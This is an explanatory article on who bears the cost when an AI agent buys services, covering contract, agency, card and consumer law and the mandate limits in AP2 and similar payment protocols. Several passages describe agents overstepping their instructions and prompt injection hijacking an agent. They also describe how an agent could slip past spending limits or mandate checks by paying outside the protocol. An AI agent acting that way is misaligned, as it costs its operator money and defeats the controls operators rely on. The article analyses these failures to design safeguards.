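Stripe Projects lets developers and their agents buy infrastructure and software from independent providers. Its developer terms, last updated on 18 March 2026, make the user responsible for everything the agent buys, "as if you had taken the action yourself" (Stripe, 2026). This includes purchases that the user never authorised or reviewed, that exceed the agent's authority, or that result from bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe.

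Users also declare that they are acting as a business, developer or professional and not as a consumer, and agree not to use the providers' services for household purposes. These terms weaken any later claim under consumer law, which provides most legal rights to cancel.

The host, not Stripe, is the seller in these transactions. It charges the card and has the user as its direct customer, and the two of them have to settle any dispute. Stripe may help them communicate but accepts no duty to resolve it. An operator who bought the two-year plan this way would have to complain to the host.

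The host probably could not enforce the user's promise to Stripe, because the terms exclude third-party beneficiaries. It could still cite the promise as evidence that the operator had accepted responsibility for the agent. A court might also refuse to enforce such a broad clause. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, mentions the argument that terms placing all responsibility on users could be unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. A business would find that harder to argue than a consumer would.

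### Electronic agents and the error rule

Even without Stripe's terms, US law would probably treat the order as the operator's own. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Its drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition.

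UETA has a narrow rule that lets an individual undo an order made in error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule would help someone who typed 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page.

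The two-year plan meets few of these conditions. The operator's own agent chose the term, and the official comment limits the rule to errors made by individuals. If the host's checkout page showed the term and price before payment, the agent had a chance to correct the order. The site has been online for three days, which may count as a benefit. A company could not use the rule, since it is not an individual.

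Under the Future of Privacy Forum's more generous reading of the rule, individuals may be able to avoid a purchase made by their agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and sellers cannot remove this right by contract. An individual operator could try that argument, but the official comment weighs against it.

A separate UETA rule covers parties that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If the host had agreed to send every order back for confirmation but failed to, the operator could avoid the purchase, provided the operator had followed the procedure and the check would have caught the error. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. It helps the operator most when the seller had reason to know something was wrong. A host would have no reason to question a two-year order, but it might if an agent bought 24 identical plans for one site.

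### What "get hosting" authorises

The operator has a little more room to argue under agency law, which governs people who act for others. A representative has actual authority to do what the principal expressly or implicitly asked for. Apparent authority depends on what the principal's conduct leads the other side to believe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for a particular show at up to $400. An instruction to "get hosting" is less specific because it leaves out the price, the provider and the term.

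The agent therefore had implied authority to choose ordinary details, and hosts commonly sell plans of one to four years. The operator could argue that two years was unreasonable if the agent knew that the site was for a one-month event or that the operator always paid monthly. Without such evidence, the purchase was probably within the agent's actual authority.

If the instruction had been "get hosting, month to month", the agent would have had no actual authority to buy two years, but the host would have seen only a valid card and a completed order form. By giving the agent a working card, the operator may have given it apparent authority. The operator can rely on a limit against the host only if the host could see it, for example in a signed mandate sent with the payment. An operator that keeps using the site after discovering the two-year term also weakens its case, because a court may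 treat continued use as approval.

All of this applies agency law by analogy, since an AI agent is not a legal person. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had not applied these principles to autonomous AI systems as of October 2025. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as UETA does, it might not consider whether the agent had authority.

An operator who cannot recover the money from the host may try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, places the real legal risk in this kind of dispute. Existing statutes do not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, so the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records survive. Goodwin's example is a flight connection that meets the user's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.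 The user never said that the connection had to be practical, just as the operator never said how long the hosting should last.

### When a card payment counts as unauthorised

US credit card rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the rule with official commentary as *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. The rule defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is liable if that person overspends, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

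By that reasoning, the operator owes the $216. Telling the issuer on day three that the agent's authority has ended would protect the operator from later purchases but not from this one. The rule also doesn't fit an AI agent neatly, because it refers to use by a "person", and if the agent is only a tool, the cardholder used the card.

The $50 limit also covers business credit cards, though an issuer and a company can agree on different terms if the issuer supplies ten or more cards for the company's employees. Most other rights in the same regulation protect only consumers. A business that disputes an incorrect charge has to rely on the issuer's own rules, according to BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019).

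Different rules apply if the agent pays in another way:

- **Consumer debit cards and bank transfers.** Regulation E governs these. Goodwin interprets it to mean that a payment is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that the regulation provides no clear framework for an agent that disobeys.
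- **Business bank transfers.** If the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.
- **Cryptocurrency.** There is no card issuer to reverse the payment, so the operator depends on the seller for a refund.

In November 2026 the dispute-management company Chargeflow (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on how either card regulation applies to AI agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from the same month, reports that banks treat an agent's purchase as authorised, and that American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

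### A card dispute, step by step

If the host refuses a refund, the operator can ask the card issuer to take the money back, which is called a chargeback. The details vary between card networks, but the usual sequence is:

1. The operator asks the host for a refund and keeps the reply.
2. It reports the charge to the issuer and gives a reason, such as fraud, a service that never arrived, or a refund that the seller promised but did not pay. Card networks often allow about 120 days. For a billing error on a consumer credit card, US law gives the cardholder 60 days from the first statement that shows it.
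3. If the issuer accepts the claim, it normally credits the operator provisionally and recovers the money from the host's bank, which takes it from the host and often adds a fee.
4. The host accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order, the terms on the checkout page and logs showing that the site was online.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide.

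The operator has a weak case for disputing the charge for the two-year plan. The host delivered what it advertised, and a fraud claim would be false because the operator gave the agent the card. A card issuer investigating a fraud claim may compare the purchase with earlier ones and ask what the cardholder knew about whoever used the card. The operator has a better case if the host advertised a 30-day refund and then refused to pay it.

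Consumers have somewhat broader grounds for undoing a purchase, because they can dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some buyers who simply regret a purchase to claim one of these problems. If the buyer wins, the seller usually bears the loss, and a seller with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

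No general rule determines what happens to the service during a dispute. Hosts commonly treat a chargeback as an unpaid bill and suspend the account, and many reserve the right to close it. OpenAI, as described earlier, removes the disputed amount from the customer's credit. A host can also leave the site running while it contests the chargeback, or restore a suspended plan if it wins. It may also suspend the customer's other accounts, including those hosting sites the operator wants to keep.

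A dispute is therefore an unreliable way to stop an agent. As with an unpaid AWS account, it is safer for the operator to save the records it needs, delete the site and revoke any access keys before a suspension. Deleting the site also stops the operator from receiving any further benefit, which helps its claim for a refund.

### Withdrawal rights in the EU and the UK

A consumer in the European Union would be in a much stronger position. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys a service online can normally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. If the consumer asked for the service to start immediately, the seller can charge for the part already delivered. A consumer who withdrew on day three would pay about 89 cents and get back the rest of the $216. Since 19 June 2026, sellers that make contracts through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal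 function.

Withdrawal ends the contract but may not shut down the server. Under the directive, a consumer who withdraws must stop using the digital service, and the seller may block access but does not have to. An operator still has to delete the site or check that the host has closed the account.

An operator who reviews card statements only once a month can easily miss the chance to use this right. For digital content such as downloaded software, consumers can lose it as soon as delivery begins if they agreed to immediate delivery and acknowledged that this would end the right. It protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession, so a company that buys hosting for its own website doesn't have it. An individual who declared a business purpose in order to use Stripe Projects would at least have to explain why they now claim to be a consumer.

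The UK has a similar 14-day right under 2013 regulations. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds rules for consumer subscriptions, including reminders, easier cancellation and a new cooling-off period when a contract renews for a year or more. The government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so an operator should check whether they apply to its contract. The new rules do not protect business buyers either.

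### Cancellation rules in the United States

US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. Its subscription rules mostly cover automatic renewal, so they would prevent an unwanted third year of hosting but would not entitle the buyer to a refund for the first two.

The main federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). Those duties protect consumers, and it is unclear whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's informed consent.

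In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a stronger "click-to-cancel" rule that required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) reopened the rulemaking in March by asking for public comments. The older rule, still in force, covers product-of-the-month clubs and similar plans, and FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to only 25 sellers. ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that a new version is probably years away.

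States and cities have gone further. California, Colorado, Vermont and Virginia are among the states with their own laws on automatic renewal. New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026. It was the first by a US city and covers renewing subscriptions offered to consumers there, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). The Unsubscribe Act, proposed in Congress, would add an opt-in step before renewal (Patton, *Subscriptions Under Scrutiny*, February 2026).

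Card networks have their own rules for free trials. Visa requires sellers to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge. The link, like a registrar's renewal reminders, may go only to the agent's mailbox.

### Should an agent's mistakes be reversible?

Sellers have good reasons to want sales to be final. A host cannot see the instructions an operator gave its agent, and may already have paid a registry for a domain included in the plan. If operators could cancel whenever an agent chose badly, they could take the two-year discount, use the site for three months and then cancel by blaming the agent. The sellers' advisers Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) expect honest mistakes and buyer's remorse to cause more trouble than traditional fraud. UETA's drafters were similarly concerned about windfalls when they denied relief to anyone who had already benefited from a mistaken order.

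Buyers can reply that the seller controls the checkout page and could easily ask for confirmation of a long term. Agents are also easy to steer, as the shopping experiments with "Overall Pick" labels showed, so a seller may have contributed to the mistake. And the operator may never have seen the terms, which a human buyer would at least have had the chance to read.

The seller of a prepaid service can refund the unused part, a compromise that is harder to apply to other goods. After three days, the host has delivered less than 1% of the two-year plan. It could refund the rest, minus any domain fee or similar cost it cannot recover, and lose little except the sale. A short refund deadline would stop operators from buying long plans to get monthly service at the lower long-term rate. AWS already accepts returns of smaller Savings Plans within seven days, and OpenRouter refunds unused credit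 within 24 hours.

### Proposals from 2026

The card networks have concentrated on proving what the user authorised. Goodwin reports that companies enabling agent payments must now register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, apply matching limits and keep records. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants humans to have a chance to refuse. Umoh (2026), in *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you*, points out that an agent could stay within its budget and still book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date.

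Better records would help when an agent has disobeyed a clear instruction. Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer, the agent's supplier and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none connects the charge to the user's instruction. The article proposes a chain of signed records that would make this connection, including a structured version of the task for the user to approve before the agent starts. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require covered agents to keep records but would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

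FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* suggests that the parties should decide by contract who bears such losses, without waiting for courts or regulators. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposed new laws for AI agents in September 2026 and said that audit trails show what happened.

However, even a perfect audit trail for the two-year plan would show only that the operator asked for hosting and the agent bought it. Luitel's approval step could have prevented the purchase if the structured task had included a maximum term. McLaughlin's could have done so if the approval request had shown the two-year term as well as the $216 price. Goodwin comes closest to proposing this kind of safeguard, recommending that payment platforms analyse sellers' terms and warn users about unfavourable ones before the agent pays.

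## Limiting contract length at the moment of payment

An operator could avoid most of these disputes if the payment system refused the two-year plan before the agent paid for it. Payment systems for agents can already check the price, the seller and the product. The main ones don't limit how long the purchased service may run, but at least one, AP2, has a place where such a limit could be added.

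### What AP2 checks

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard now being developed at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in online. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate describes the payment and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

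Operators who are present approve the finished order. If they will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. Before the sale goes through, the seller and the wallet must check the order against the limits using ordinary, predictable code, not a language model. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they think nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent.

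Version 0.2 defines ten limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the first eight in the table, and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lists the last two.

| Limit | Mandate | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Payment | How often the agent may pay, and how many times |
| Payee | Payment | Who may receive the money |
| Instrument | Payment | Which card or account the agent may use |
| Initiation provider | Payment | Which company may start the payment for the operator |
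| Amount | Payment | The smallest and largest single payment |
| Budget | Payment | The total of repeated payments |
| Reference | Payment | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to |
| Execution date | Payment | The dates between which the payment may happen |
| Merchant | Checkout | Which sellers the agent may buy from |
| Line items | Checkout | Which products the agent may buy, and how many |

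None of these limits how long the purchased service may last. Two of them involve time, and an operator could easily mistake both for limits on service length. An execution date in April means only that the agent pays in April, and the payment could cover service until 2036. The recurrence limit in AP2's example allows one payment a month, up to twelve times. If each payment buys a year and the provider adds the terms together, the agent ends up with twelve years of service rather than one.

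The mandate also expires. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The example mandate, from April 2026, allows a payment of up to $200 and is valid for one hour. The agent uses it within 20 seconds to buy $199 sneakers. In the same hour and under the same limit, it could have bought a year of hosting for $120, so the expiry doesn't limit the contract's length.

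AP2's limits apply to the amount of money an agent can spend, but not to the length of a contract. According to AP2's security notes, the limits keep the worst effects of a bad choice "strictly bounded" even if someone has manipulated the agent, but that is true only of the amount spent.

An earlier version of AP2 could require purchases to be refundable, and a2a-ap2, independent software based on that version, includes this setting. Version 0.2 does not list it. A refundable plan would have made the $216 slightly easier to recover. AP2's original roadmap also mentioned standard procedures for subscriptions as possible later work.

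### Why a spending cap is not a term cap

By default, Stripe Projects limits spending to $100 a month for any one provider, according to Cloudflare. Stripe's *projects billing* describes a command that lets an operator set a different monthly limit for one provider or for all of them together. The command has no setting for the length of a plan.

The longest term a spending cap allows is the cap divided by the price per period, so this limit depends on what the agent buys. The prices here are assumptions.

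| Purchase | Price | Longest term for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | $10 a year | 10 years |
| Small hosting plan | $4 a month | 25 months |
| Server | $50 a month | 2 months |
| API credit | $50 of use a day | 2 days |

A ten-year domain registration, the longest ICANN allows, costs exactly $100 at $10 a year. At the OSIR example's price of $10.39 a year plus fees, the agent could register the domain for at most nine years.

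Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem, because a cap high enough for the expensive service allows a very long term for the cheap one. To prevent a two-year domain registration, the operator would have to set the cap below $20, and the agent couldn't pay for even one month of the $50 server.

The cap also resets every month, so an agent can buy a ten-year domain each month and spend $1,200 over a year without exceeding it. The default cap applies to each provider separately. Banna counts 49 providers in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, so an agent that used them all could spend $4,900 a month unless the operator set an overall limit. Banna also describes a page that shows each project's current and past costs across providers. A ten-year domain would probably appear there only as a single charge in the month of purchase.

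A limit on each payment works better when the operator knows the prices in advance. If a host charges $15 a month or $120 a year, a limit of $20 per payment allows the monthly plan and blocks the annual one. It would still allow a two-year domain registration that costs $20 or less.

### What Mastercard's, EMVCo's and MPP's designs add

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what a user authorised an agent to do. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that buyers, sellers and card issuers can all consult in a dispute. Verifiable Intent is designed to fit with AP2 and has similar limits on agents' purchases. Revka, an independent agent program that follows the specification, includes eight such limits: merchant, line items, payee, amount, budget, reference and two kinds of recurrence, one for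 payments the seller schedules and one for purchases the agent schedules.

Both kinds of recurrence can have an end date for payments, but this date doesn't limit the length of the contract. If the operator sets it to 31 December and the seller charges for a year of service on 1 December, the service runs until the end of the following November.

According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a mandate for an agent acting alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, but an agent could use a 30-day mandate on its last day to buy a three-year plan. The document separates limits that software enforces, such as amount, payee and merchant, from informational descriptions, such as a product's name or size. The term of a plan named "Hosting, 24 months" would therefore appear in a field that software doesn't have to check.

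EMVCo, the technical body behind the card industry's shared specifications, is working on purchases that happen over time. On 1 September 2026 it published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record that sellers, issuers and others could consult and update before, during and after a purchase, with consultation open until 30 September (EMVCo, 2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* explains the need with a series of $70 purchases. The first three may each comply with the customer's instructions, but a fourth could exceed the monthly limit even though the card is valid and the seller has done nothing wrong. No seller would notice, because each sees only its own sale.

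A record like this could hold the date each service is paid through, as well as the amount spent. EMVCo's announcement mentions cumulative budgets and recurring purchases but not the length of a service. The instructions customers are likely to register may not mention it either. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of telling an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. An agent could follow that instruction and still move every subscription from a monthly plan to an annual one, since the price per month would fall.

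The closest thing to a term limit is in the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which software uses to pay for access to online services. MPP's *Subscription* describes a fixed charge for each billing period. The seller's payment request states the period's length in days, weeks or months. The seller can collect at most one charge per period, and must collect the next charge before granting access in a new period. If the operator withdraws the funds, access ends when the current period does.

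The remaining term can never exceed one billing period, but MPP lists no maximum length for that period, so a seller could ask for 36 months. An optional expiry date limits future charges but would not shorten a period the agent has already paid for. The operator's software can read the length before it agrees, however, so it could refuse any period longer than a month. AP2 would need an addition to allow the same check.

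### A maximum-term limit for AP2

AP2 lets anyone define a new limit by specifying a unique name for its type, a schema that lists its fields, and a rule for evaluating it. A limit on contract length could be quite simple.

The type could be called "maximum term", with a prefix to avoid clashes with limits defined by others. Its schema would need only one field, a number of days. The schema should fix the unit because units are easy to confuse. AP2's own documents define the amount limit in whole cents, but one of their examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program wrote the maximum term in days and another read it in months, a 30-day limit would become 30 months.

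The schema also has to specify which fields the agent can hide. AP2 lets an agent hide parts of a mandate that a seller doesn't need, such as the names of other shops on the list. The maximum term should always be visible, because a hijacked agent could otherwise hide it.

The evaluation rule compares the maximum with an end date in the checkout, the description of the order that the seller signs. If the seller signs the order at time *t*, the service ends at time *E* and the maximum is *M* days, the order passes when

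*E* − *t* ≤ *M*.

There are three possible results.

| End date in the signed checkout | Result |
|---|---|
| Within the maximum | The agent can complete the purchase |
| Later than the maximum | The seller asks for the operator's approval |
| Missing | The seller refuses the order |

AP2 already has an error, "unresolved_constraint", that brings a human back into a purchase. Sellers return it when they don't recognise a limit or cannot confirm that the order meets it, and the operator may then approve the order directly. A term that is clearly too long would normally produce a different error, "invalid_mandate", which ends the attempt. So the new rule would have to specify that a long term counts as unresolved until the operator approves it.

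An order with no end date is safer to refuse. AP2's wording would let the seller pass it to the operator, but the operator would have no date to judge it by either. After a refusal, the agent can look for a plan that states its term. The operator would leave the limit on contract length out of a mandate for purchases such as shoes, which have no end date.

Suppose the operator sets a maximum of 31 days and the agent chooses the two-year plan on 10 August 2026. The host's checkout gives an end date of 10 August 2028, so the host returns the unresolved-constraint error. The operator declines, and the agent tries again with the $15 monthly plan. That plan ends on 10 September, exactly 31 days away, so the order passes.

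Limiting contract length at the moment of payment works only if the operator can see the contract's end date. AP2's sample approval screen has a table listing each product's name, quantity, price and total. An operator would see one hosting plan for $216 and could approve it without knowing that it lasts two years. The table needs another column for the end date.

### Details the rule has to get right

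A commitment billed monthly has two end dates, one for the period already paid and one for the contract. The rule should use the later date. Otherwise the 31-day limit would block a prepaid year but allow a three-year Savings Plan with no upfront payment.

One maximum will not suit every service. Registrars sell generic domains by the year, so a 31-day limit would rule out those purchases. The operator could sign one mandate for registrars with a maximum of 366 days and another for hosts with a maximum of 31 days, using the merchant limit to restrict each mandate to the intended sellers.

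The maximum also doesn't include any grace period after the paid term, such as the weeks for which an expired domain may keep working.

A more serious weakness is that the company that wants to sell a two-year plan also decides whether it is too long. Under AP2, sellers check the checkout limits, while wallets and card networks check the payment limits. The payment mandate identifies the order by a hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents, so a bank that receives the mandate learns the price and the seller but not the length of the plan.

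The operator could ask the wallet to check the term as well. That would require an end date in the payment mandate, and the wallet would learn slightly more about what its customers buy. AP2 allows extra sharing if the parties agree to it. A wallet has less reason than a host to favour a long contract, so the loss of privacy seems worth it.

Even if only the seller checks the mandate, it helps the operator in a later dispute. The seller has received a signed statement that the agent may not buy a term longer than 31 days, so it can hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to buy two years. The signed order and the receipts are evidence of this.

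Sellers would also have to adopt the limit. AP2 requires sellers to treat any limit they don't recognise as failed. This is safe, but until a host's software supports the maximum term, every order with that limit would go to the operator for approval. AP2 also leaves the contents of a checkout to a shopping standard such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. For hosting, that standard would need to include the end date in a form that software can read.

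Outside groups have started to extend these systems. In *Verifiable Intent*, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) propose limits for Mastercard's design that depend on outside conditions, such as whether a stock exchange is open. Their proposal relies on the same safeguard, that software must reject a mandate containing a limit it doesn't understand. They published the proposal as an internet draft, which doesn't need a standards body's approval, and someone could propose a maximum contract term the same way.

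### A workaround with line items

An operator can get part of the benefit now from AP2's line-item limit, which lists acceptable products by identifier, often the seller's stock code, and gives the quantity of each. If the list contains only the code for the host's monthly plan, the agent cannot buy the annual one. Quantities must also match exactly, so an order for twelve monthly plans fails when the mandate allows one.

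The operator has to find the codes before the agent starts shopping, which defeats much of the purpose of having the agent compare hosts. The operator also has to trust that each code means what it appears to mean. Some sellers may use one code for a hosting plan and let the buyer choose the term on the next page, so the monthly and annual orders would both match the list and differ only in price. Adding a maximum payment of $20 would block the $120 annual order.

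This workaround is most practical for routine purchases from a few known providers. A company whose agents always use the same two hosts could keep a short list of monthly plans and check it whenever prices change.

### Where a maximum term breaks down

A 31-day limit would send every purchase of API credit at OpenAI or Anthropic to the operator, because that credit lasts up to a year. Runware's credit never expires, so its checkout would have no end date and the order would fail. An end date estimated from past use would be unreliable, since the agent can slow its spending.

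A dollar limit suits prepaid credit better than a time limit. The operator could allow balances of up to $100 and accept not knowing exactly how long they will last. Providers could also sell credit that expires after 30 days, which would give the checkout a real end date.

An agent could buy a month of hosting twelve times in one afternoon, and every purchase would pass a rule based only on the length of each item. The checkout should instead give the date the account will be paid through after the order. The first purchase on 10 August extends the account to 10 September and passes. The second would extend it to 10 October, which is 61 days away, so it goes to the operator.

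Measuring contract length from the date of the order also covers services that start later. AWS sells Capacity Blocks up to eight weeks ahead, so a 14-day block could end 70 days after the agent pays, but a rule that counted only the 14 days would allow it.

But the host can add up the months only if the agent uses one account. An agent with two accounts could buy August on one and schedule September on the other. This gains the agent little while each order is limited to 31 days from the order date, but the agent could still pay for several servers at once. AP2's other safeguards reduce the number of purchases. Unless the operator has allowed repeated payments, the agent must not reuse an open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. The agent's own software is partly responsible for enforcing this rule, and AP2 permits wallets and networks to reject overlapping orders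 but doesn't require them to.

Replacing a mandate can also reset the count. The payments company Dakota describes this problem with spending limits in its documentation page *Amend a mandate*. The system recorded spending separately for each mandate, so cancelling one and creating another gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate without losing the record of what the agent has spent. A record of paid-up service would also need to carry over when a mandate changes.

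**A seller might give the wrong date.** A host might state 31 days at checkout and then provide a year. The host may be dishonest, but a "first year free" promotion or a software error could have the same effect. The seller's signature proves that it wrote the date, but not that the date is right.

When a limit depends on a fact that the buyer cannot verify, Borthwick and Msebenzi require a signed statement from an outside party, which the operator names when it signs the mandate. Their definition covers conditions that neither the buyer nor the seller controls, so the length of a hosting plan doesn't fit it. The idea would work best for domains, because a registry keeps its own record of when each name expires. The registry could confirm the date only after the purchase, but an operator who checked within five days might still get a refund. Nobody outside a hosting company has a similar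 record of its customers' plans, so the operator would have to look in the account.

The operator can use the end date in a signed checkout even if it turns out to be wrong. If the checkout lists an end date of 10 September and the server is still running on 11 September, the operator can show the host its own statement and ask it to stop the service.

**Payment outside the protocol.** The maximum term has no effect if the agent types a card number into an ordinary web page. Under AP2, the wallet releases a payment credential only after checking the payment mandate, but the agent can bypass that check if it also has a company card or a cryptocurrency wallet. A seller can return an error to indicate that it doesn't support mandates, and the purchase may then continue in a conventional way. The operator should make sure that a person completes the purchase in that case, rather than letting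 the agent try again in a browser.

Money already at a provider is harder to control. If the assistant in the OSIR example had $90 left in its registrar balance, it could buy a nine-year registration at $10 a year without a new card payment, so the wallet would have nothing to check. A limit at the moment of payment can restrict the size of such a balance, but the registrar would have to control how the agent spends it.

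### Capping prepaid value, or paying as you go

The operator could instead limit the unexpired prepaid value across all of the agent's purchases. If that total is *V* and the cap is *C*, a new purchase at price *p* is allowed only when

*V* + *p* ≤ *C*.

Unexpired prepaid value doesn't reset each month, unlike the spending counted toward a monthly cap. The agent that buys a $100 ten-year domain every month for a year stays within Stripe's default cap each time, but after the twelfth purchase it holds $1,145 in unexpired prepaid value. If that value were capped at $100, the first domain would use up the entire allowance. A year later, only $10 would be available again, enough for one more year of one domain.

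This rule handles credit well, because $80 of unused credit counts as $80 however slowly the agent spends it. It also covers months bought one after another and purchases spread over several providers. But it allows the first ten-year domain registration, because the cap limits money, not time. An operator worried mainly about waste might be satisfied with it, but one worried about shutdown would also need a maximum term.

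The value cap also requires a complete record of the agent's purchases, with prices, end dates and current credit balances. A seller has only part of that information, and a card network has no data on how much credit the agent has used. The operator or a service like EMVCo's Intent Services would have to keep the record.

A simpler rule is to pay for each period as it begins, or for each request. Under MPP, a seller can use a "charge" when one payment covers one request, or a "session" when it meters use and doesn't know the final cost in advance. An agent that pays for each request has no prepaid months of service left when the operator withdraws the money. Paying per request suits model calls and data lookups, but a website has to stay online between visits, so its shortest practical payment period is usually an hour, a day or a month.

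The table compares the rules for an agent whose operator has cancelled its only payment credential. It ignores grace periods.

| Rule | Longest a service can continue | Most money tied up in unused service | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 monthly spending cap per provider | Ten years, for a $10-a-year domain | Can grow every month | Payments to each provider |
| 31-day maximum term | 31 days | Up to 31 days of every service | The end date of each order |
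| $100 cap on unexpired prepaid value | Ten years, for a $10-a-year domain | $100 | Every purchase and credit balance |
| Payment for each request | Until the request is complete | The price of the current request | The price of each request |

A 31-day maximum on contract length needs a spending cap alongside it, because the agent could still rent a thousand servers for a month.

### The price of short terms

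A maximum term makes the operator give up the discount on long plans. In the hosting example, paying monthly for a full year costs $60 more than paying in advance, so an operator with 20 such sites pays $1,200 more a year. Part of that extra cost is worth paying if the operator may well close some sites early, as the earlier comparison of discounts and withdrawal probabilities showed.

Limiting contract length costs least for the purchases that spending caps handle worst. If a domain costs $10 a year for any term, buying one year at a time loses no discount, though the operator loses some protection against price rises and has to renew the name each year. A one-year limit on domains therefore costs almost nothing and removes up to nine years of remaining term. Long server plans have larger discounts, but they also cost more, so an ordinary spending cap is more likely to block them anyway.

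Short terms can also interrupt a service the operator wants to keep. An agent that pays monthly has to make twelve payments a year, and an expired card or a forgotten renewal can take the site offline. Agents in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, often became less reliable over long runs. A prepaid year would keep the site online during a temporary problem with the card. For a clinic's appointment page, an interruption might be worse than paying for a few unused months.

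The approval step makes this trade-off easier, because the operator doesn't have to forbid long terms. It could let the agent buy monthly plans without asking and require approval for anything longer. An operator who expects to keep a $100-a-month server can then approve the $960 annual plan and save $240. If agents ask too often, though, people may start approving without reading. A sensible operator would have the agent ask only when the discount is large, and otherwise choose the monthly plan.

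For most small agents, it makes more sense to allow prepayment for a month of hosting, a year of a domain and a small credit balance, and to require approval for any other prepayment, than to refuse all prepayment. Refusing it would resemble the laws that restrict advance payment by many public bodies, but a new customer may not find a provider willing to bill after use, and the bill would still arrive after the budget was gone.

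## Who owns the accounts an agent opens

A maximum term applies only to an agent's future purchases, so it cannot shorten a plan the agent has already bought. To end that plan early, the operator has to sign in to the account or persuade the provider to close it. The provider takes instructions from the account holder of record, regardless of who paid.

If an agent buys the $120 hosting plan with the operator's card but signs up with its own email address, the operator may not be able to persuade the host to close the account by showing a card statement. Hosts have reason to be careful because people often pay for websites that belong to somebody else, as when a company pays for a contractor's server. If hosts deleted sites whenever the payer asked, a client who had fallen out with a web designer could take down the designer's other work too. If the agent signs up with the operator's address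 instead, the operator can reset the password and delete the site within minutes.

### The Cloudflare and Stripe flow

Under the scheme that Cloudflare and Stripe launched on 30 April 2026, a new account normally belongs to the operator, because it takes the email address of whoever signed in to Stripe. Cloudflare describes these steps:

1. The operator installs Stripe's command-line tool and signs in to Stripe.
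2. The agent searches a catalogue of services and picks one, such as a domain name.
3. Stripe vouches for the user's identity to Cloudflare.
4. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the user gets a request to grant access to it. Otherwise Cloudflare creates an account for that address.
5. Cloudflare sends a working token to Stripe's tool, which stores it where the agent can use it. The agent then buys the domain and puts the site online.

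Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms of service, but Stripe documents a setting, intended for scripts and agents, that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt. Operators see a request to grant access only if they already have a Cloudflare account, so they may be less likely to notice when an agent opens a new account than when it uses an existing one.

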